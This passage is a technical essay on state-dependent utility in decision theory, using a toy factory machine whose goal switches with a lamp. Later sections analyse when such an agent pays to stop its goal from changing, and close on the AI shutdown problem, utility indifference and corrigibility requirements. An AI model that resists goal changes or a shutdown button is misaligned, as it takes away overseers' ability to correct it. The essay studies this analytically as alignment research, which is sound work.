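Tsakas shows how large the error can be with a variant of the story. A man is completely paralysed by a neurological disease and may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she gains $90,000 if he stays paralysed and loses $10,000 if he recovers. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference means she puts his chance of recovery at 90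 per cent. But she may value money far more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If she actually puts his chance of recovery at 10 per cent, the same indifference means a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Her insurance decisions are consistent with either belief, and with any probability in between.

*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes from examples of this kind that nobody can test whether the probabilities in Savage's model are a person's beliefs, even if the person has beliefs that probabilities can measure and makes choices that obey expected utility theory.

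One line of work tried to solve this problem by adding new kinds of data. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), Karni and Schmeidler tried to derive probabilities and utilities together without restricting how preferences in one state relate to preferences in another. In 1983 they published a version with Karl Vind that combined ordinary choices with preferences over hypothetical lotteries, in which the theorist stipulates the probabilities of the states. That version used only lotteries sharing one stipulated set of probabilities. Karni and colleagues now concede that the beliefs it yields depend on which set the theorist picks, so the problem remains. The original model, which was not published until 2016, admits all such lotteries and avoids this defect. Jacques Drèze, who published Aumann's letter, instead studied agents who can influence which state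 occurs.

### Known odds and proxies

In the factory there is a simpler remedy, because the foreman can choose a coin with any bias and tell the machine what it is. An observer raises the announced chance of red step by step and notes when the machine gives up A for C. The switch comes at x = 4/3, so if it happens at a chance q*, the relative scale is

s = (4/3) × (1 − q*)/q*

A switch at 57 per cent implies a scale of 1, as in U1, and a switch at 21 per cent implies a scale of 5, as in U2. This assumes that the machine believes the announcement and does not care how the lamp gets its colour. The switching point determines the scale but not the offset, because the offset adds the same amount to every batch at each setting of the coin.

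Nobody can set or announce the odds that a paralysed man will recover, so Tsakas adds a second uncertain fact, a *proxy*, that is related to the first and whose odds the agent does know. Suppose the husband takes part in a drug trial, and his wife knows that he had a 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug and otherwise received a placebo. An experimenter asks her to bet on which he received, first supposing that he has recovered and then supposing that he has not. A dollar may be worth more to her if he recovers, but each bet pays out in only one of these states, so that factor applies to both sides of the bet and cancels, just as a_k cancels in the proof for a known cue.

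Suppose these bets imply that she sees an 80 per cent chance that he received the drug if he recovers, and a 40 per cent chance if he does not. The weighted average of these figures must equal the known 50 per cent, so she must put his chance of recovery at 25 per cent, since 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50. She therefore sees a 5 per cent chance that he received the placebo and recovers, and a 45 per cent chance that he received it and stays paralysed. Given the placebo, his chance of recovery is 5 in 50, or 10 per cent. Because a placebo has no effect on recovery, she would also have put his chance at 10 per cent had there been no trial.

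The method rests on four conditions. First, the wife must have no stake in what her husband received, the proxy, once she knows whether he has recovered. This condition fails if the drug has lasting side effects. Second, some value of the proxy, here the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. Third, she must accept the stated odds of the proxy. Fourth, the proxy must be related to his recovery, or her answers would fit every possible belief. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can sometimes refute the first three conditions but never verify them, and can test the fourth only if the first holds. He compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces an assumption that is hard to defend with one that is easier to defend. The experimenter can also choose among proxies. One alternative is whether a doctor who predicts recovery is an expert or a charlatan,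 which are equally likely. Another is whether the husband carries a gene that half of all men carry and that matters only for recovery.

A proxy can also distinguish the two machines that chose alike. Suppose the machines do not know how the foreman sets the lamp, but do know that half of all lamps have a new controller and half an old one, and do not care which kind they have. An engineer offers each machine two sets of bets on the controller, one conditional on red and paid in staples, the other conditional on green and paid in clips. One machine's bets imply a 70 per cent chance of a new controller given red and 30 per cent given green. These average to the known 50 per cent only if the machine gives red a probability of 1/2, so its relative scale is 5. The other machine's bets imply 55 and 25 per cent, which average to 50 only if it gives red a probability of 5/6, so its relative scale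 is 1.

Tsakas's uniqueness theorem does not support his suggestion that the method gives meaning to preferences between states themselves, or his claim in the earlier version of the paper that it would show that the wife prefers her husband to recover. Once the belief is known, the theorem fixes the utility function for each state except for one multiplier shared by all states and a separate constant for each state. Those constants are the relative offsets. The wife's bets can show that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers, but they would be the same if she hoped that he would not. Likewise, a machine with U2 would make the same batches if we subtracted 100 from its whole red column, although it would then have a strong preference against red lamps.

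### Keeping the choice open until the cue arrives

Now suppose the machine can leave the wire uncut until the coin has landed and then choose a batch. With U1 it will make A under green and B under red, which has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. The best batch it could fix in the evening has an expected utility of 5, so keeping the choice open is worth 2. If the foreman instead tossed the coin and set the lamp in the evening, the machine would make the same batches, so learning the colour early is also worth 2.

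We can measure this value by the number of clips the machine would agree to give up if the lamp turns green, in return for being able to wait. With U1 it would give up to 4 clips, because a one-half chance of losing 4 matches the expected gain of 2 from waiting. With U2, waiting raises its expected utility from 10.5 to 15, so it would give up to 9 clips. With U3, waiting raises its expected utility from 8 to 10, so the limit is again 4 clips, because the offset cancels here too.

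Under an extended function that takes the delivery colour as an argument, waiting to see the colour is never worse than choosing in advance, as long as the delay does no harm in itself and does not affect the odds. For each colour, the best batch for that colour is at least as good as any batch the machine could fix in advance, so the average across colours is at least as good too. Waiting is strictly better unless one batch is best under every possible colour.

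The present-goal rule leads to the opposite preference. If the lamp is green this evening and the machine commits now, it gets 10 clips. If it waits, there is an even chance that the lamp turns red and the wire becomes staples, so it expects only 5 clips. It would give up to 5 clips to have the wire cut tonight. An early toss would harm it in the same way, because a red lamp would change its goal before it started work. A cue-blind machine is indifferent, since it expects to make A either way.

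| How the machine evaluates futures | Best batch fixed tonight | Choice kept open | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 5 | 7 | To wait |
| U2 | 10.5 | 15 | To wait |
| U3 | 8 | 10 | To wait |
| Present-goal rule, lamp green tonight | 10 | 5 | To commit |
| Cue-blind rule, lamp green tonight | 10 | 10, as it plans | Neither |

This comparison avoids the confound between scale and odds, because neither can reverse the result for an extended function. An observer who knows neither can still tell a machine that pays to keep its options from one that pays to lose them. Paying to lose options is strong evidence against an extended function of this kind, but it does not prove that the agent's goals change. In a model of temptation by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, an option can make a person worse off even if the person never chooses it, because resisting it takes self-control. Such a person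 might also pay for a shorter list of options.

Economists call the desire to keep options open a *preference for flexibility*, and they study it through choices between menus, meaning sets of options from which the agent will choose later. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, illustrate it with a diner who does not know whether she will want salad or steak this evening and therefore books a restaurant that serves both. David Kreps modelled such choices in 1979. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini extended his model in 2001 to menus of lotteries, and in their version a menu M is worth

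V(M) = Σ μ(s) × [the highest value of U_s among the options in M]

Here each s is a taste the agent may turn out to have, μ(s) is the probability the agent assigns to that taste, and U_s is its utility function if it has that taste. The tastes are subjective, since no outsider needs to observe a signal like the lamp. If we treat the lamp machine's two columns as the two tastes, the formula gives the table's figures for waiting.

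Choices between menus have the same confound as bets. Suppose a machine has U1 and puts the chance of red at 5/6. It values waiting at 5 and its best fixed batch at 3.5. These values are a third of those for U2 with a fair coin, which are 15 and 10.5, and both machines would give up as many as 9 clips to wait. Ahn and Sarver point out that we cannot tell from preferences over menus whether a taste matters because it is likely or because the options differ greatly in utility when it occurs.

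Ahn and Sarver's solution is to also observe what the agent later chooses from the menu. The frequency of each later choice gives only the probability of the corresponding taste, while choices between menus give that probability multiplied by the taste's strength, so the two kinds of data together determine both. In the factory, an observer notes that the machine would give up as many as 9 clips to wait, then counts how often it makes staples when it is free to choose in the morning. If it makes staples on half of the mornings, the scale is 5. If it makes them on five mornings in six, the scale is 1. Ahn and Sarver prove that any two descriptions that fit both sets of data agree on the probabilities and on the relative scale of every taste. Each taste still has its own free constant, so the data do not determine the offset.

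The result assumes that the agent foresees its later choices, and two axioms express this. If adding an option makes a menu more attractive, the agent must sometimes choose that option. And if the agent sometimes chooses an option for a reason other than breaking a tie, adding it must make the menu more attractive. Someone who pays extra for a restaurant that serves salad and then always orders steak violates the first axiom.

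These axioms test which tastes the agent foresees, but not whether it has their probabilities right. Suppose the coin is fair, but a machine with U1 believes that the chance of red is 5/6. It foresees both colours, so it satisfies both axioms. The procedure takes the probability of one half from the observed mornings, then adjusts the scale to fit the machine's willingness to pay. The machine therefore appears to care five times as much about staples, when it actually has a false belief. Ahn and Sarver describe their choice of probabilities as a normalisation and defend it as more compelling than assuming that utility is the same in every state. Their defence is fair, but the scale is a measurement only if the agent's beliefs match the frequencies. If the agent completely overlooks a taste, the later choices still show how often it occurs, but the taste's scale cannot be determined.

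Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, separates beliefs from tastes without observing any later choices. His example is a retailer who signs a supply contract today and will learn tomorrow whether demand is high or low. Only she will know the level of demand, so the contract cannot mention it. But it can let her choose from one range of quantities if a public index of consumer confidence is high and from another if it is low. Suppose she would use a particular option only if demand were high, and she is indifferent between a small improvement in it under high confidence and a larger improvement under low confidence. Both improvements matter to her only when demand is high, so the strength of her preference cancels out of the comparison. If the probabilities of the index are known, her indifference shows how much more likely she considers high demand under high confidence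 than under low confidence.

The factory version shows how such ratios determine the probabilities. Each evening a forecast card reads "red" or "green", each half the time. Suppose the machine is indifferent between one extra staple on red-lamp mornings after a "red" card and three extra staples on red-lamp mornings after a "green" card. It must then treat a red lamp as three times as likely after a "red" card as after a "green" one. Suppose it is also indifferent between three extra clips on green-lamp mornings after a "red" card and one extra clip on green-lamp mornings after a "green" card. It must then treat a green lamp as a third as likely after a "red" card as after a "green" one. The only probabilities of a red lamp that meet both conditions are 75 per cent after a "red" card and 25 per cent after a "green" card. If the cards carried no information, both ratios would be 1 and any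 probability would fit. Sadowski's central axiom requires, in effect, that the public signal be informative enough about the agent's future tastes. Sadowski's method, like Tsakas's, relies on a second variable with known odds and on comparisons within a single column.

### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

All these difficulties arise because expected utility is a weighted sum, in which a larger weight and a larger utility have the same effect. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen shows that the two can have different effects under other decision rules. His simplest example is a buyer of injury insurance who has no idea how likely an injury is and judges each policy by whichever outcome is worse for her. She buys cover until being injured with the payout is as good for her as being healthy after having paid the premium. We can therefore infer from her purchase that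 two outcomes in different states have equal utility, which we could not infer from any purchase by an expected-utility maximiser.

A lamp machine that judged each batch by its worse colour would also reveal its offset, because the offset would affect which batch it made. Under U1, A and B would both score 0 and C would score 3, so the machine would make C. Under U3, A and C would both score 6, since A's worse outcome is red and C's is green, so the machine would be indifferent between them. With an offset slightly above 6, it would choose A. The offset makes no difference to a machine that maximises expected utility before a fair coin toss.

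Mononen proves this for a broad class of models in which the agent considers a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Choices determine the relative scales, the relative offsets and the overall range of probabilities that the agent considers. In a still broader class, where the agent also gives some of these probabilities less credence than others, choices determine the scales and the range of probabilities but not the offsets. Both results require what Mononen calls *full-dimensional uncertainty*, which means that the agent is unsure of the relative likelihood of any two states that matter to it. They fail for an agent that satisfies the fourth of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, about mixing both options with a third lottery, and for any event on which all the probabilities agree, such as the toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair. Announcing the odds therefore makes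 Mononen's method unusable, although it helps an observer measure the scale of an expected-utility maximiser.

Baccelli had already argued that the problem affects agents less if they depart from expected utility, using a proof in which the probabilities of the states depend on the option under consideration. Mononen accepts the general idea but rejects the proof because those option-dependent probabilities are not unique, and makes a similar objection to Drèze's earlier theorems. Not every departure from expected utility helps. Mononen cites a 2020 result by Karni in which letting the probabilities depend on how the outcomes rank does not separate beliefs from utilities. Baccelli also cautions that, even when such methods work, a set of probabilities inferred from a cautious agent's choices may reflect its dislike of uncertainty as well as its beliefs.

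## Choices that can change the cue

An engineer now fits the machine with an arm that reaches the lamp's switch. The machine sets the colour first and then makes its batch, which is A after green and B after red. Under U1, green yields 10 and red yields 4, so the machine sets the lamp to green. Under U2, green yields 10 and red yields 20, so it sets the lamp to red. Under U3, both colours yield 10, so it has no preference.

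If s is the relative scale and o is the relative offset, the machine prefers red when 4s + o is greater than 10. When the machine could not control the chance of red, the offset added the same amount to every option, so it did not affect the choice. Now the offset counts in full if the machine chooses red and not at all if it chooses green.

The offset o matters even if the machine's choice only changes the probability of a red lamp. Suppose the machine has no arm, but the foreman inspects the goods before he sets the lamp. He sets it to red with probability 1/4 if he finds batch A, 1/2 for C and 3/4 for B. With a scale of 1, A is worth 7.5 + o/4, C is worth 4.5 + o/2 and B is worth 3 + 3o/4. The machine makes A if the offset is below 9 and B if it is above 9.

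U3's indifference depends on which batches are available. Its offset of 6 equals the difference between 10 clips and 4 staples, so U3 would not be indifferent if the batches differed by another amount.

| What the machine can make | Best under green | Best under red | U3 sets the lamp to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 10 | 10 | Either |
| B or C | 6 | 10 | Red |
| A or C | 10 | 9 | Green |
| A, B or C, with twice the wire | 20 | 14 | Green |
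| A, B or C, with half the wire | 5 | 8 | Red |

An engineer who chose the offset to make the machine leave its switch alone would have to change it whenever the wire supply changed.

### What the three rules predict

Under the present-goal rule, a machine with a green lamp expects 10 clips if the lamp stays green and none if it turns red. It therefore leaves the lamp green, and it would give up almost 10 clips to stop the foreman from changing it. If the lamp is red, the machine counts staples instead. It expects 4 if the lamp stays red and none if it turns green, so it keeps the lamp red and would give up almost 4 staples to do so.

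This resistance follows from the rule whenever the same batches are available under both colours. With a green lamp, the machine will make the batch with the most clips. With a red lamp, it will choose from the same list, so it cannot make more clips than it would under green. Changing the colour therefore never helps by the machine's present standard, and it does harm unless one batch is best by both standards. The argument fails if the change also makes new batches available. If a red lamp unlocked a batch of 12 clips and 5 staples, a machine with a green lamp would turn the lamp red to get the clips.

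When the lamp is green, a cue-blind machine expects to make A whether or not anyone touches the switch, so it doesn't turn the lamp red on its own or give up anything to keep it green. The foreman can easily exploit this by offering it one clip to turn the lamp red. The machine accepts because it expects to have 11 clips, but it ends up with 1 clip and 4 staples.

Once a later-goal machine has a scale s and an offset o, it assigns 10 to a green lamp and 4s + o to a red lamp, as an extended function does. It prefers the same colour whatever colour the lamp shows now.

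### Testing the machine under both colours

An engineer can test these predictions by keeping the list of batches fixed, setting the lamp to green, and finding out whether the machine will pay to keep it green, pay to make it red, or do neither. The engineer then repeats the test with the lamp set to red.

| Agent | Lamp green now | Lamp red now | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | Pays to keep green | Pays for green | One-way steering |
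| U2 | Pays for red | Pays to keep red | One-way steering |
| U3 | Pays for neither | Pays for neither | No steering |
| Present-goal rule | Pays to keep green | Pays to keep red | Two-way resistance |
| Cue-blind rule | Pays for neither | Pays for neither | No steering |
| Later-goal rule | As its scale and offset dictate | The same colour as under green | One-way steering, or none |

The engineer needs both halves of the test, because U1 and the present-goal rule predict the same behaviour while the lamp is green.

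One-way steering is good evidence for a fixed ranking of colours and batches together, but it cannot distinguish an extended function from the later-goal rule with the same numbers. If there is no steering, the agent may be cue-blind or may have an extended function that happens to balance, like U3. Withdrawing batch A shows which, because U3 then favours red while the cue-blind machine still does nothing. However, an agent whose function has a built-in compensating term, which removes any gain from changing the cue, would also do nothing.

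Two-way resistance points to the present-goal rule, but an extended function can imitate it if it also penalises changes of colour. Suppose a machine has U1 but loses 7 whenever anyone changes the lamp. When the lamp is red, keeping it red is worth 4 and changing it to green is worth 10 − 7 = 3, so the machine keeps it red. It also keeps a green lamp green. If a green lamp would bring 12 clips instead of 10, this machine would accept the change from red, because 12 − 7 = 5 is more than 4, whereas a present-goal machine with a red lamp would refuse the change even for a million clips.

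No agent in the table pays both for red under green and for green under red. Pettigrew describes a person, Giang, whose attitude resembles one half of that pattern. Giang values seriousness and does not value frivolity, but he would like to value frivolity slightly more, and he expects his values to shift if he spends time with his friend Gail. In Broome's terms, the cue is both a cause and an object of his preferences. A switching family whose members rank only worlds cannot represent a preference about one's own future values, so the prediction of two-way resistance applies to agents whose present goal does not concern the cue.

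### Paying for a lock and then for its key

Under the present-goal rule, a machine can make two purchases that cancel each other out. On Monday the lamp is green, and the foreman has scheduled red for Tuesday and Wednesday. The machine will make its next batch on Wednesday. For one clip from its stock, it can fit a lock that will hold the lamp at green on Wednesday. It expects to gain 10 clips, so it buys the lock. On Tuesday, under the red lamp, an engineer unexpectedly offers it the key for one staple. The machine now expects to gain 4 staples by removing the lock, so it buys the key. On Wednesday the lamp is red and the machine makes B, as it would have done without either purchase, but it has one clip and one staple fewer, so it is worse off by both of its standards.

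No extended function can predict both purchases if paying a fee never makes an outcome better and an offer does not itself change what an outcome is worth. To predict that the agent buys the lock, a function must rank a locked green Wednesday with one fee paid above a red Wednesday with no fees. To predict that the agent buys the key, it must also rank a red Wednesday with two fees above the locked green one. It would then rank a red Wednesday with two fees above a red Wednesday with none, which contradicts the assumption about fees. Adding Monday's and Tuesday's colours to the function does not help, because they are the same in all three outcomes.

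The example relies on the key being a surprise. If the machine knew on Monday that it would buy the key, it would not buy the lock, but it would pay up to 10 clips for a lock with no key. Foresight does not prevent every loss, however. If a coin will decide Tuesday's colour, the lock gives an even chance of 10 clips, which is worth more than the one clip it costs. The machine knowingly buys the lock, and half the time it later buys the key. This version is weaker evidence against a single function, because a machine with one function that favours a green Wednesday only after a green Tuesday could treat the lock as an ordinary option that it sometimes discards.

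A Dutch book is a set of trades that guarantees a loss, although each trade looks attractive when the agent makes it. Selden and Wei list vulnerability to Dutch books among the problems of changing tastes. They also give conditions under which a consumer with changing tastes acts like one with a single utility function, and these conditions can reduce that vulnerability.

### Changing tastes: Strotz and Hammond

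Shefrin (2025) notes that economists who speak of changing utility functions usually mean that people appear to change their minds over time. The classic treatment is by Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, where the cue is the date. A person at date τ values a plan of consumption C by adding up

λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t)

over all dates t. The weight λ depends on how far away a date is from the present. As the present moves forward, the same future date gets a new weight.

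Suppose the weight on utility is 1 now, 0.5 one year ahead and 0.4 two years ahead. A person can have 10 units of utility in one year or 15 in two. Today these are worth 5 and 6, so the person plans to wait. A year later they are worth 10 and 7.5, and the person takes the 10. Strotz proved that such reversals never occur if the weight falls by a constant proportion per period. The weights at one date are then a positive multiple of the weights at another, so the utility functions for different dates represent the same preferences and the switching family in effect has only one member.

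For everyone else, Strotz described two strategies. A person can *precommit* by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz took his academic salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it earlier. He expected people to regret their precommitments later, since otherwise they would not have needed them. The machine that pays for a lock on Monday and a key on Tuesday follows this pattern. The second strategy, *consistent planning*, is to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow. The present-goal rule includes this foresight.

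Nobody can stop the date from changing, so Strotz's precommitments act on the options. The lamp machine could control either its options or the lamp, which gives another way to separate the models. Suppose the lamp is green today and will be red tomorrow. The machine can choose a lock that keeps the lamp green, or a clamp that forces it to make batch A under the red lamp. A present-goal machine values these equally, because each yields 10 clips. For a machine with U1, the lock is worth 10 and the clamp is worth 0, less than the 4 it would get by doing nothing. A machine whose extended function uses tomorrow's colour may accept a loss to control the lamp, but never to stop itself from making the batch that is best for that colour. An observer who sees the machine only under a green lamp can therefore still tell U1 from the present-goal rule.

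Strotz asked why people do not precommit more often, and answered that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. He compared the person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest controls the yearly income of an estate until he dies, and then the next eldest takes over. The eldest can set up an irrevocable trust, or he can be especially generous to his favourites now because they will lose out later. The present-goal machine took the second course when it used its spare spool on Monday to keep the spool from becoming staples on Tuesday.

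In Strotz's model the person's tastes change with the date, but in Peter Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) they change because of what he chooses. A potential addict can abstain from a drug or try it, and after trying it he can stop or continue. At the start he ranks trying and stopping first, abstaining second and addiction last, but once he has tried the drug he will prefer to continue. If he foresees this, he abstains; otherwise he tries the drug and becomes addicted. If continuing is impossible, perhaps because there is only one dose, the person with foresight tries the drug and stops. No single ranking of the three outcomes produces both of his choices, since abstaining in the first case requires ranking it above trying and stopping, and his choice in the second case requires the reverse.

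Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, give a condition on choices that identifies Strotz's model with foresight. If a set of later options is divided into two parts, the agent must find the whole set exactly as good as one of the parts, because it expects to choose from that part. Unlike Ahn and Sarver's diner, it never gains from having both. An observer can also infer from its ranking of sets what it expects to do. For example, a machine's lamp is green today and will certainly be red tomorrow, and the machine ranks three arrangements for tomorrow, which are A alone, B alone, and an open choice between them. A present-goal machine ranks A alone first, and finds the open choice no better than B alone. A cue-blind machine finds the open choice as good as A alone, and better than B alone. A machine with U1 finds the open choice as good as B alone,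 and better than A alone.

In the same paper, however, Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a model of self-control can reproduce any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory. Suppose a consumer puts money in an account that she cannot open early. In Strotz's theory, her present self is binding a later self with other tastes. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, her ranking can be the same in every period. She likes the closed account with low early spending best, an open account with high early spending second, and an open account with low early spending least, because resisting temptation would be too unpleasant. Offering to open the closed account would not show which explanation is right, because the offer itself would tempt her. The argument from the lock and the key therefore rules out a single function of worlds and colours, but not one that also depends on what else the agent could have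 chosen.

### Giving every self a weight

Strotz concluded that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and that comparing their utilities is as hard as comparing those of different people. Pettigrew had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change his values. He accepts the comparison with a group and builds on it, arguing that a person in this position should choose as a collective of selves with different values.

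The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Pettigrew's rule to a machine much like this one. It has made 500 paper clips, each worth 1 unit. It can keep its goal and make another 500 clips, or adopt a new goal and make 500 staples, each worth 10 units under the new utility function. Under its present function, keeping the goal is worth 1,000 and changing it is worth 500, so a standard agent keeps its goal. Under Pettigrew's rule, the machine averages the values from its present and future functions. Keeping the goal is worth 1,000 under both. Changing it is worth 500 under the present function and 5,000 under the future one, which averages 2,750 with equal weights, so the machine changes its goal.

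This result depends on the relative scale. With equal weights, the machine changes its goal only if a staple is worth more than 3 units. Goldstein wants machines to let people change their goals, so he welcomes the change, but he recognizes that the machine would also have a reason to seek out any utility function that assigns large numbers. He cites Pettigrew's remedy of giving less weight to selves whose values are further from the present self's values. In this example, the machine keeps its goal if the weight on the staple function is below 1/9.

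For the lamp machine, let α be the weight on the later function and 1 − α the weight on the present one. A weight of 0 gives the present-goal rule and a weight of 1 gives the later-goal rule. With the numbers from U1, staying is worth 4 when the lamp is red. Turning the lamp green is worth 0 to the present function and 10 to the later one, for a weighted value of 10α, so the machine turns it green if α is above 0.4. When the lamp is green, staying is worth 10 and turning it red is worth only 4α, so the machine always stays. The rule predicts two-way resistance for weights below 0.4 and one-way steering for weights above 0.4.

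Raising the stakes again distinguishes this kind of resistance from the present-goal kind. With a weight of 0.2 on the later function, the machine gives up a red lamp and its 4 staples for anything above 20 clips. The present-goal machine would not make this trade for any number of clips. Calculating the threshold for an aggregating machine requires the relative scale of the two functions and, in general, their offset, and a switching family has neither.

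In one of Pettigrew's cases, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities. He favours this now but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Under the present-goal rule he signs, and once retired he would pay to be released. Under the later-goal rule he doesn't sign if only his retired self's view counts. If both views count, his choice depends on their weights and on how strongly each self cares.

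Asking the person afterwards may not settle such cases. Pettigrew discusses an objection by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein to using this test for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. If a nudge changes a person's values, the person may approve of it only because of that change. The present-goal machine is an extreme case. It approves of whichever colour the lamp currently is, so its approval after a change is no evidence of which colour is better. A person may also come to regret either choice. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she had not bothered, but if she does not write it, she will keep her present standards and wish that she had.

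### What influence reveals about scale and offset

The economists who studied state-dependent utility saw influence over the state as a solution to their own problem. Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, imagines an Olympic archer who is offered a bet on his own result. If he would collect $100,000 for losing, he may aim to miss. Economists call this *moral hazard*, a term from insurance, where fire cover may make an owner careless.

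An observer can detect the archer's influence without watching him aim. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether he gets a prize for winning or for losing. If he wants the toss to come before the contest, he presumably plans to aim accordingly. Suppose he can give himself any chance of winning from zero to one half. If the toss comes first, his chance of getting the prize is 1/2 when it is for winning and 1 when it is for losing, an average of 3/4. If the toss comes after the contest, his chance is 1/2 however he aims. The standard theory requires him to be indifferent about the order, while Drèze requires only that he never strictly prefer the later toss. Given the other usual conditions, Drèze proves that the agent values a bet at its highest expected utility over some set of probabilities.

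Suppose the factory machine has a hidden arm that can set the chance of red anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. It has agreed to deliver batch C, and an observer offers to add clips or staples. With U1, C is worth 6 under green and 3 under red, so the machine raises the chance of green to 3/4. An extra clip is then worth 0.75 to it and an extra staple 0.25. With U3, C is worth 6 under green and 9 under red, so the machine raises the chance of red to 3/4, and the two values are reversed. A machine with U1 would therefore accept one clip in place of three staples, while a machine with U3 would accept one staple in place of three clips. Before a fair coin toss that neither could influence, both would have traded one for one. Because the offset of 6 now affects which trades the machine accepts, the observer can detect it without seeing the arm.

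Influence also limits how freely an observer can trade odds against scale by multiplying a colour's chance and dividing its utilities by the same number. The new chances must still add up to 1. At a chance of one half for each colour, the multipliers 1/2 for green and 3/2 for red satisfy this, as do many other pairs. But if the machine can reach chances of both 1/4 and 3/4, the multipliers must satisfy two equations:

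3/4 × m_green + 1/4 × m_red = 1
1/4 × m_green + 3/4 × m_red = 1

The only solution is 1 for both, which fixes the relative scale. The offset is also fixed, because adding a constant to only one column would change the comparison between the arm's two settings.

Edi Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* instead assumes that the observer can see the agent's actions as well as its bets. It uses *constant-utility bets*, whose payoffs exactly offset the difference that the outcome makes to the agent. For a machine with U3, one such bet pays 10 clips under green and 4 staples under red, and another pays 6 clips under green and nothing under red. With either bet, the machine is equally well off whichever colour the lamp shows. Comparing the two bets shows that 4 staples add as much utility as 4 clips, so the scale is 1. The second bet shows that a red lamp with no staples is worth 6 clips,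 so the offset is 6.

The machine might still dislike moving its arm, which would make a constant-utility bet hard to recognise. Karni deals with this by letting the agent receive information before it acts. A report that the arm's gears are loose changes how much the arm affects the lamp, but not the effort of moving it. If the machine's preferences between arm positions vary with such reports, it still has a stake in the colour; otherwise, those preferences reflect only the effort, and the bet is a constant-utility one.

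### Baccelli's counterexample

Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, shows that influence of this kind is not always enough to identify an agent's beliefs when utility depends on the state, although Drèze and Karni both claimed that it was. In his example, the agent can change the probability of each of three states, but the first and third are always equally likely.

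Suppose the lamp has a third colour, amber, and the machine has a dial that sets the chance of each colour. Green and red each have chance p, which the dial can set anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and amber has the remaining 1 − 2p. Let u be the utility of the payoff the machine receives under a colour. The following two descriptions fit its choices equally well.

| Colour | Chance, first description | Utility, first description | Chance, second description | Utility, second description |
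|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | p | u | p/2 | 2u |
| Amber | 1 − 2p | u | 1 − 2p | u |
| Red | p | u | 3p/2 | 2u/3 |

In each row, the chance multiplied by the utility is the same in both descriptions. The chances in the second also add up to 1 at every setting, because green's chance falls by exactly as much as red's rises. So the two descriptions give every bet the same value at every setting of the dial and predict the same choices. Yet in the first, green and red are equally likely and matter equally, while in the second, red is three times as likely as green and matters a third as much. The choices don't determine the offsets either, since we could add 5 to the utility of every green outcome and subtract 5 from that of every red one, and the two changes would cancel at every setting.

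Dreze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, correctly require the set of reachable probabilities to be full-dimensional. Baccelli objects to their later paraphrase of this condition, that the agent must believe it can influence the probability of every state. The machine with the dial satisfies the paraphrase but not the original condition. For n colours, full dimension requires n settings whose lists of probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a sum of multiples of the others. With three colours, a machine that could give any one of them a chance of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each would meet this condition. With two colours, any two different settings are enough, so the counterexample does not affect the original lamp. Karni's uniqueness theorem also rules out the dial, because it requires the average of any such set of multipliers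 to differ between some of the agent's actions, and the multipliers 1/2, 1 and 3/2 average 1 at every setting.

Baccelli adds that an agent with hidden influence over the outcome can make the same bets as an agent with none. In his simplest model, the agent with influence values each bet by the most favourable probabilities it can bring about. A powerless optimist, who considers several sets of probabilities possible and always trusts the most favourable, would make the same choices. Neither gains from hedging. Before a fair coin toss, a machine with U2 valued batch C at 10.5 and B at 10, so it preferred C, the hedge. With an arm that can raise the chance of red to 3/4, it values B at 15 and C at 12.75, so it prefers B. A machine that merely assumed the lamp would turn out well would also prefer B. To rule out optimism, an observer has to see the arm move or know the odds.

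His last objection applies even when the reachable probabilities are full-dimensional. Each probability describes the lamp given some attempt to influence it, so an observer cannot learn from the set how likely red is when the machine leaves the lamp alone. This is a strong objection to a method for discovering beliefs, but a weaker one here, where the aim is to find the scale and the offset. A greater difficulty is that the method assumes one stable utility function. A present-goal machine would give up any number of staples for one clip under a green lamp, and any number of clips for one staple under a red lamp. An observer who uses bets and a hidden arm to measure the scale therefore has to repeat the measurement under each present colour, and can treat the result as part of an extended function only if the two measurements agree.

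## Single functions designed to leave the cue alone

AI safety researchers have tried to design a single utility function for an agent with a stop button. The agent should pursue one goal until someone presses the button and another afterwards, without trying to cause or prevent the press. A present-goal machine fails because it tries to keep its current cue from changing, and U3 succeeds only with one supply of wire.

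*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that planned to defect would normally also plan to seize the detonator. If it valued an explosion exactly as much as a successful defection, it would have no reason to seize the detonator.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, posed the *shutdown problem* as a small model of correction in general. They set five requirements for the agent's utility function:

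1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The cue is a button. Let N be the utility function for the normal goal and S the one that should guide the agent after someone presses the button.

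### Plain compounding

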